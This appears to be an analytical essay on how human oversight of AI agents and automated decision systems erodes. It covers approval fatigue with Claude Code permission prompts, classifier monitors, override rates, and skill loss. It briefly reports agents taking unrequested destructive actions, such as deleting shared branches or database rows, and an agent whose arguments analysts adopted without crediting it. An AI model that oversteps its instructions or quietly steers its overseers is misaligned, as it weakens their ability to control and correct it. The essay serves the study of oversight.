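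The testers may have been indifferent, since they had no stake in the code and deleting everything in a test environment does no harm. Research on automation bias suggests that this could matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weak or absent where experts did tasks that matched their real work, and suggests that participants in other studies had little incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Developers working on their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%, but we can't estimate how much more from the testers' results.

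The decline over the session is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study could not measure whether any one tester got worse. It compared testers who saw the command early with others who saw it late, and Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the command's position at random. The late group may have contained more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

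Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It gave no false-alarm rate for either side, so the comparison is incomplete, since a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. These problems are unlikely to account for the entire gap of 75 percentage points. Willison, a longtime sceptic about the security of coding agents, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the commands.

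People do much better when they know what to look for. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reported on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, players caught about two-thirds of the threats. They knew the game was testing whether they could spot threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, so they had good reason to suspect each one.

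The game also used different commands and players from Anthropic's study, so the gap between 13.6% and two-thirds doesn't measure the effect of rarity alone. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved a familiar-looking command for analysing a program's size, even though the agent's log, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the command also sent data to an outside server. Players also made the opposite error, blocking a routine command for clearing old build output 45% of the time. They missed more harmful commands towards the end of the game, perhaps because they were tired or because time was running out.

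Developers may review approval requests less closely as the requests mount up. As of November 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, still treated this as a hypothesis for future research, which seems fair given the evidence. The user accounts and Anthropic's results both support the hypothesis, but a proper test would plant several dangerous commands at random points in each person's session, in work that the person cares about.

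### Following a wrong verdict

Automation bias can occur without a long run of prompts. Psychologists distinguish between errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment that tested both. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

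Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted each one. They also did better overall, because the aid was usually right. An organisation that judged the aid by total performance would be correct to adopt it on that measure, but its staff would become much worse at catching the aid's mistakes.

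Professionals do this too. In a related simulator study, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today (2000). They had five other indicators of an engine fire available, and they later said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones. The suggestions were staged and were wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, so these figures don't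 show how often radiologists receive bad advice in practice.

Letting people check an AI's answers does not necessarily stop them from trusting the wrong ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and told them it was usually but not always right. Participants could research the answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with 192 people, some of whom read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

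A trial with a more capable agent found stronger deference. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with Claude Code and recommend a policy. The work involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. For each, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

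Since neither option was wrong, the trial measures deference and not error, and an analyst who found a good argument persuasive did nothing foolish. What the analysts said later is more worrying for anyone who relies on human sign-off. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor who interviewed them would have heard a confident expert giving reasons, and could easily have mistaken a coin flip for independent judgement. (Anthropic ran this trial too, though the result is hardly an advertisement for its product.)

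Some recent experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. The rates of automation bias in the two samples were 3.9% and 9.0%, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

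These results show that people don't simply believe whatever a computer tells them. They conflict less with the radiologists' results than the percentages suggest, because the 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, whereas the radiologists' figures cover only the cases where it was wrong. Both of the newer experiments also had people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may protect them. It did not protect the analysts much. Among those who had already taken a side, the agent's preference made a difference of 53 percentage points in how many switched. Perhaps an agent that argues its case is harder to resist than a bare recommendation.

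The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if correcting them took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Refusing an agent's command may also take more work than approving it, because approval takes one keystroke and refusal may mean working out what the agent should do instead.

### Trusting silence

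A monitor that allows most actions without comment rarely gives people a wrong verdict to follow. The greater risk is that they stop checking the actions it does not flag. The experiments with medical experts and West Point cadets provide little evidence about this risk, because both counted only cases where people followed wrong advice.

People come to trust a monitor's silence because the actions it doesn't flag are so often safe. In the worked example, the monitor raised no alarm for 94,915 actions, of which 10 were dangerous, or about one in 9,500. A developer who rechecked those actions might go for months without finding a dangerous one, and would be right to think that any particular action was almost certainly safe. But those 10 are a tenth of all the dangerous actions, and nobody else is looking for them.

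Skitka's students behaved much as this would predict. Without the aid, they missed 3% of the six unannounced events. With it, they missed 41% of the same events, although nothing on the gauges or map had changed. Testing the person and the monitor separately and multiplying their miss rates would therefore underestimate how often both miss an event. Here, that method would predict about 0.18 joint misses per 100 events, but the real number was 2.44.

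Overconfidence in the aid does not seem to be the cause. The aid announced 94% of events, and the students relied on it even though they guessed that it announced only about 81%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka compares this to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort when they share a task with others.

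If the problem is shared responsibility, adding another person may not help, and a second experiment in the same report suggests it doesn't. Skitka's team had 144 students work alone or in two-person crews, again with an aid that missed six events. The crews missed as many of these events as the students working alone. Telling participants that they must verify all of the aid's output made no difference, nor did displaying "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

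This difference makes sense, because a trained person can check a specific wrong instruction but has nothing specific to check when the machine is silent. One possible remedy is an AI that withholds its prediction in uncertain cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the cases where a real problem goes unrecognised.

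## What override rates can and cannot show

The override rate is the share of a machine's warnings, recommendations or requests that people reject. Organisations can usually compute it from logs they already keep, so it is an obvious first figure to check when asking whether people still exercise judgement.

However, a doctor who overrides a drug alert lets the prescription go ahead, while a developer who refuses a permission prompt keeps the command from running. A doctor who stops paying attention will probably override more alerts, and an inattentive developer will probably refuse fewer prompts. So clinicians aren't necessarily more independent of their software than developers are, even though they override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts and developers refuse only a few per cent of prompts.

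Overriding a machine's recommendation can make the outcome safer or more dangerous. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations people rejected and what happened as a result.

### Two teams with the same rate

Suppose two teams each review 10,000 requests from an agent, ten of them dangerous. Each team rejects 300, an override rate of 3%.

| | Careful team | Random team |
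|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 10 | 0 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 290 | 300 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the careful team from the random team. The careful team reads every request and rejects anything it can't account for. The random team rejects about one in 33 requests without reading any. It caught no dangers, though it had roughly a one in four chance of catching at least one by luck.

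Reviewers who never made a mistake would reject only the ten dangerous requests, or 0.1%. If the manager required a rate of at least 3% as proof that reviewers were paying attention, they would have to refuse 290 harmless requests to meet the target, while the random team would meet it with no effort.

The override rate limits how many dangerous requests people could have caught, because they cannot catch more than they reject. If 500 of 10,000 requests were dangerous and a team rejected 300, it must have missed at least 200. If only ten were dangerous, the same 3% rate is compatible with catching all of them or none.

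### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic. The company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% alone is weak evidence of that, since careful reviewers would also approve nearly all harmless prompts. The contrast with plans is better evidence, because it shows that people who use this agent are willing to tell it no. The contrast also fits with approval fatigue.

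Users may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. For example, a plan for a login page might use the wrong software library. A command to list the files in a folder gives them much less to disagree with. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because the agent hasn't started the work yet. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than the average user, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the same people account for both rejection rates. A fairer comparison would measure how often one group of users rejects plans and commands that experts consider equally flawed.

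The 97% also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A user who clicks "don't ask again" adds one approval to the statistics but may be approving hundreds of later commands.

These exits can raise the override rate while review gets worse. Suppose half of all prompts go to impatient users who refuse 1% of them, and half to patient users who refuse 5%. The overall rate is 3%. If the impatient users switch their prompts off, the rate rises to 5%, although nobody is reviewing more carefully and half the commands no longer get any review.

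Anthropic's test with planted commands gives some idea of where real users fall between the careful team and the random one. Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they had refused 3% of prompts at random, they would have refused about 3% of the dangerous ones, so they probably used some judgement, but they were much closer to the random team than to the careful one. The 3% figure comes from ordinary users, because Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless prompts.

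The same caution applies to rates that make a monitor look good. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the auto mode classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of recent sessions. Anthropic calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but a classifier that blocked actions at random could produce the same rate.

### Clerks who could say no but rarely did

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed the person and entered the answers, the program calculated a score from 24 items of data, and the clerk could accept or change the group. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks changed just under 1% of results. In later counts, the share was still below 4%.

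The program put around 30% of the people it assessed in the third group, to whom job centres offered little in practice. None of the people assessed had a legal right to challenge the computer's decision or demand that a person intervene.

The clerks' agreement with the program does not show that they trusted it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. There is also little reason to think that clerks agreed because the results were accurate, since the labour ministry's internal documents show that it adjusted the formula to divide people into groups of roughly predetermined size.

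AlgorithmWatch gives more mundane reasons. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to write a justification if they changed a result, but not if they accepted it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes the same fear more generally: people hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to have been correct. Accepting the result is safer for a clerk, who can then blame the computer if it was wrong.

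*How Context Matters*, a study of oversight by the Polish caseworkers, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their working conditions. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as factors that shape oversight. That seems right for Poland, where a course on automation bias would not have given the caseworkers more time or made their supervisors more forgiving.

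The official rate also missed some of the clerks' influence. For example, clerks had to choose one of 22 options to record a person's main obstacle to finding work, and they sometimes chose answers to steer the result. If the program then produced the group the clerk wanted, the log recorded agreement. In many offices the computer effectively made the decision, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, so a single national figure describes neither very well.

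### Police officers who could only raise the score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire and the system assigns a risk level, which determines the police protection she receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers can raise the level but not lower it, and that they keep the automatic level in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, produced the report without access to the system's data.

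The 95% comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which is much too old to describe current practice. Spain introduced a new version of the questionnaire in 2019 and has since replaced the whole platform with VioGén-2, whose operating protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, still relies on the 95% to argue that human oversight of VioGén became a formality. Eticas is also inconsistent about the figure. In one passage it describes the 95% as the share of officers who left the score unchanged, which would be a different statistic because it wouldn't show how many scores the other officers changed.

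On paper, the officers have a strong veto. They deal with every case, including those the system rates as low risk, and they can draw on the woman's own account. They can only raise the risk level, but that is the change needed to catch a danger the system has missed.

Sanz Gallardo argues that they rarely use this power because the automatic level anchors their interpretation of the case, and heavy workloads and standard procedures encourage them to accept it. These explanations are plausible, but the article does not test them. The one-way rule makes the 95% even harder to interpret, because an officer who thinks the level is too high has to leave it unchanged and is counted as agreeing. But if the system already tends to overestimate risk, few levels will need raising, and 5% could be about right.

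Sanz Gallardo describes the 2025 reform as an attempt to restore the officers' judgement. The reform abolished the "no risk" category and required officers to gather more information about the context of each case. The 2014 figure predates these changes, so it cannot show whether officers now raise more scores.

### Hiring managers who never opened the file

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. Most employers said the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates themselves. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many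 applications.

In the ICO's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicks the button to reject the candidates.

The ICO does not give an override rate, and an overall rate could easily have hidden the problem. For example, a tool might label 100 applicants green and 900 red. The manager studies the green applications closely and turns down 60, then rejects all 900 red applicants unread. The manager has overridden 60% of the green labels and none of the red ones, so a good applicant marked red had no chance of being accepted. Yet the overall override rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, which is at least six times the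 early Polish rate, and an employer could present it as proof of independent judgement.

A hiring tool can do its harm among the people it rejects, whereas a coding monitor does most of its harm among the actions it allows. Either way, an organisation has to calculate the override rate separately for the cases where a mistake would do the damage. (Some employers have dropped the human click altogether. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.)

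### Why a rate rises or falls

An override rate depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often people reject its wrong outputs and how often they reject its correct ones. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that people reject and *f* the share of correct outputs that people reject, then:

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

An ordinary log gives the total on the left but none of the three quantities on the right. A falling rate could therefore mean that the machine has improved or that its reviewers have got worse. Suppose that people never reject correct recommendations, and that the override rate falls from 8% in January to 2% in December:

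| | Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones that people reject | Override rate | Wrong ones accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 80% | 8% | 20 |
| December, better machine | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 5 |
| December, weaker reviewers | 10% | 20% | 2% | 80 |

Compared with January, a quarter as many mistakes get through in the first version of December and four times as many in the second. To find out which version is true, the organisation needs an independent way to tell which recommendations were wrong. Researchers had one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a software fault gave child-welfare screeners incorrect scores.

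Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's automatic scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. This suggests weaker review, but better scores could also explain some of the change, because the police had started using a new questionnaire only in 2019.

A high override rate is no more conclusive than a low one. People may reject many outputs because the machine performs poorly, they dislike it, or their employer rewards them for looking vigilant. The rate also covers only the cases they saw.

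The EDPS recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and treat the system as autonomous. This is a sensible default because an organisation can easily produce a respectable override rate even if its staff review little.

### What to record alongside the rate

Review time is probably the easiest measure to add. A team that spends five hours on 10,000 requests averages 1.8 seconds each, so it cannot have read them all carefully. Long times are much weaker evidence of careful review, because a prompt may sit unanswered while the developer is away. Breaking the times down by type of request also helps, because a careful reviewer might approve a familiar command in a second and spend two minutes on a deletion, and an average would hide that difference.

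The reasons people give can show whether they contributed anything of their own. Poland required a justification only when a clerk changed the result, which left about 99% of decisions unexplained and made disagreeing more work than agreeing. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases would be fairer and more informative. But people can take their reasons from the machine, as many of the analysts who worked with Claude Code did. A reason is more convincing if it includes a fact the machine did not supply, such as "two of these branches belong to a colleague who is on leave".

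Override rates should also be broken down by how difficult or risky the cases were. The careful team's 290 unnecessary refusals would mostly involve commands that looked destructive or unclear, while the random team would refuse about 3% of every kind. The person grading the cases shouldn't know what the machine or the reviewer decided, because they may treat a case as easy just because everyone agreed. Difficulty can also change over time. If users write rules that approve the easy commands automatically, the remaining prompts become harder on average, and the override rate should rise. If it stays at 3%, people may have become less careful.

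Later outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether a decision was right, but they are often missing. A command that a developer refuses never runs, and an applicant whom a manager rejects never does the job. A correct decision can also look like a mistake. If a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk level and the extra protection prevents an attack, the record shows a high-risk case with no attack.

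Bad outcomes can also mislead when nobody compares them with the whole caseload. Sanz Gallardo cites 55 women who were murdered after VioGén had classified their risk as low or negligible. Each case deserves an investigation into whether the officer had reason to raise the level. But according to Eticas, the two lowest levels made up 87% of active cases in 2021, so some murders would probably occur at those levels even with a good tool and attentive officers.

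Anthropic has published one comparison of outcomes for Claude Code. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. This comparison is more informative than the 97% approval rate because it concerns what the agents did. But users choose which mode to work in, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

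## How each step of delegation leads to the next

An organisation can lose most of its human veto without anyone deciding to give it up. It only has to make a series of choices that each look sensible at the time. The argument that this is happening has six steps:

1. Checking an agent's actions takes time that people would rather spend on something else.
2. People respond by checking less closely or by switching the checks off.
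3. A company compares its monitor with this weakened review, and the monitor wins.
4. The company makes the monitor the default.
5. People get less practice at judging actions, and employers plan their staffing around the few cases that still need a person.
6. People do worse in the next comparison, so the monitor wins by more, and the company has a reason to delegate further.

Claude Code's history provides fairly good evidence for the steps up to delegation becoming the default. The evidence that people then lose skill, and that this loss biases later comparisons, is much weaker. Without that evidence, the argument supports only a single change in who checks what, not a continuing decline.

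### The cost of checking

A developer who gets 100 permission prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each loses 50 minutes. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Part of that gap may exist because developers with a lot of work in progress gain the most from fewer prompts, and so are more likely to choose auto mode. But even if auto mode itself accounted for only a 5% increase, most managers would notice it.

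The burden on people depends on what the product asks them to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show the person all the changes together. A review at that point suits file edits, which a developer can undo, but it would come too late for the deleted branches. A sandbox also cuts the number of prompts. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. A large company may find that worth the effort, while a developer working alone will probably just click "yes" at each prompt.

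### Allow-rules and bypass mode

Many Claude Code users had stopped checking most commands before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reports that the share of active command-line users with a rule allowing some shell commands, 49.5% in June 2026, was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow, for example, any Python program, which is nearly the same thing. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who writes a rule writes a very broad one. Otherwise, about a quarter of users have one.)

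62% of users had either bypassed permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure combines users who gave up little control, such as by exempting the command that runs their tests, with users who gave up nearly all of it by bypassing the checks. The clearest figure is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Even skipping permissions isn't always careless. Anthropic advises people to do it only in isolated environments, and it doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in one. A developer who runs the agent in a disposable container with no access to the shared server isn't putting colleagues' branches at risk.

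A monitor restores some protection for users who had already stopped checking commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, so the classifier checks commands that nobody was reviewing before. Gusto, the Anthropic customer mentioned earlier, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. In cases like this, the number of prompts had eroded the human veto before the monitor was introduced.

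### What the monitor has to beat

In August, Anthropic's stated benchmark for auto mode was "an average user clicking through prompts". The classifier easily beat that benchmark in the study with planted commands.

This is a reasonable benchmark for a company deciding what to give its existing users next week. It is a poor guide to how well people could review actions, because the product that showed them so many prompts also helped to make them inattentive. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, and that people could catch 90 of them if they had only a few well-designed prompts to answer:

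| | People catch | Monitor catches | Monitor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few prompts, careful review | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Many prompts, tired review | 15 | 80 | +65 |

A company that tests its monitor against tired reviewers will adopt the monitor and catch 65 more dangerous actions, but it won't discover that better prompts would have caught 75 more.

The weak point in this objection is the figure of 90, because nobody has shown that ordinary developers can review commands that well for months, however few prompts they see. If the best they could manage were 50, the monitor would be the better choice either way. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for careful reviewers, but none of its August comparisons used them as the benchmark.

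### From research preview to default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the default in under five months. Anthropic's launch announcement gives the dates of the preview and the general release, and *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported the change of default on the day it took effect. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) described auto mode as the default on every Claude Code plan by late November.

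| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan, which users have to switch on |
| 10 July | Generally available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans |
| By 23 November | Default on every Claude Code plan |

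Anthropic's advice changed much less than the default did. At launch, the company recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The next day it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It said the mode was for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. The August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation, warns against replacing review with auto mode on sensitive operations.

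So the warning stayed in place when auto mode became the default, even though many users had now never chosen that mode. To follow the advice, a developer has to recognise a high-stakes task before starting it and switch modes. The developer who typed "clean up old branches" would have had no reason to switch, because the request sounds routine and became high-stakes only when the agent decided to include the shared server.

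A developer can switch from auto mode, the default, to manual approval with one keystroke, and an administrator can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. People who had already set another default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to change. Anthropic has also shown that a company can take back a decision it has delegated. Some unattended runs used to start in auto mode, but since version 2.1.302 they start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval and hasn't received it.

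The interface makes it easier to switch to auto mode than to leave it. In manual mode, prompts for shell commands now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and removes most later prompts. A tired developer sees that option each time a prompt interrupts them. Auto mode shows few prompts, so there are few chances to offer a switch back to manual mode.

### Making the monitor quieter

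People who bypass annoying prompts will also switch off an annoying monitor, and designers allow for this. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that users will bypass a slow or noisy safety tool. When tuning OpenAI's AI reviewer, which comments on proposed code changes, they therefore accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for comments that developers would trust, letting the reviewer miss more real bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms.

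They want the reviewer to make the comments that have the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance it has found a bug, which would take an hour to fix later. Checking the comment would take the developer ten minutes, and a false alarm would reduce trust by the equivalent of another 15 minutes. The expected value of commenting is 0.3 × 60 − 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −2.5 minutes, so the reviewer should say nothing. About three in ten such suspicions would be real bugs, and the developer would hear about none of them. If the bug would take five hours to fix, the value rises to about 70 minutes and the reviewer should comment.

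The calculation works well when the reviewer can judge how much damage a bug would do, but it is less reliable for rare, severe problems that look minor at first. It also treats each comment separately, so it leaves out what people infer when the reviewer makes no comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They also report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes afterwards, which suggests that the reviewer has so far done more good than harm.

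Anthropic made a similar trade when it added the careful second stage to auto mode's classifier, accepting more misses for far fewer false alarms, although the classifier can block an action and a code reviewer can only comment. Such a trade can easily be worth making. If a monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions but half of its users switch it off, it catches only 47.5% of them overall. A monitor with fewer false alarms that catches 83% still catches 83% overall if everyone leaves it on.

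When a designer suppresses an uncertain alarm, users who still want to exercise a veto lose a warning and a chance to practise on a borderline case.

### Why practice matters

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how automation weakens the people who supervise it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where an automatic system ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong.

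Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time just watching may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand also kept a picture of its current state in their heads, and might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build it. Someone called in during an emergency has no time for that, even though an emergency probably demands more skill than usual.

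The first automated plants avoided some of these problems because former manual operators supervised them. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators would rarely have to step in.

Even a skilled supervisor may not know what to check. Bainbridge asked how a human can tell which of a computer's decisions to accept when a plant uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task. A developer who is asked to second-guess a classifier that outperforms them faces the same problem.

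Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also worry that beginners who learn a task with an agent may never develop the skills to supervise one.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on recent AI comes from developers' own accounts and from studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and replies that users only have to evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder, not that people will fail to adapt.

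Permission prompts may also be poor practice for recognising dangerous commands. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback. A developer who approves 999 harmless commands gets hardly any feedback on whether they can recognise a dangerous one and is, if anything, practising approval. Developers might therefore lose little skill if the prompts are removed.

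Developers have more to lose in their knowledge of the project, such as which branches are on the shared server and who still uses them. They learn these things by doing the work themselves, so they learn less when an agent does it, whether a person or a monitor approves the commands. Some of the skill loss that critics attribute to monitors is probably due to the agents.

### Staffing for exceptions

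Because monitors save time, organisations also come to think they need fewer reviewers. In OpenAI's illustration of auto-review, the user decides on three requests instead of 720. At a minute each, that takes three minutes instead of twelve hours. An employer who gets used to the three minutes is unlikely to keep paying reviewers for twelve hours. If the monitor later proves worse than expected, there may be nobody available to take over.

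Some of Anthropic's customers already organise their work this way. Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has them return finished pull requests by morning. Engineers on Adobe's merchandising platform team also review finished pull requests. These engineers can still veto the code an agent submits, but not what it did while they were asleep.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The people interviewed reported that their companies had mostly slowed hiring instead of cutting staff, and that AI often paid off best where they had redesigned jobs to suit it. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn to do the work by hand, which was the worry about later generations of plant operators. This evidence is only indirect, because the interviews covered work in general, not the staffing of human review, and a company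 can hire less without losing the people who know its systems best.

### Skill after exposure to AI: the colonoscopy studies

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After they had started using AI for some patients, the rate in examinations they did without it was 22.4%.

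That fall of about a fifth could matter a great deal to patients. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a reason for further research, not proof that AI causes lasting harm to skills.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

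| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

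The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite research showing that doctors move their eyes less when the AI is on, which could mean people change how they look for things before they lose any ability to recognise what they see.

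Developers in auto mode are more like the Polish doctors, because they judge an occasional command while the monitor handles the rest. Even if the effect lasts only as long as people use the AI, it would persist in an organisation that never plans to switch its monitor off.

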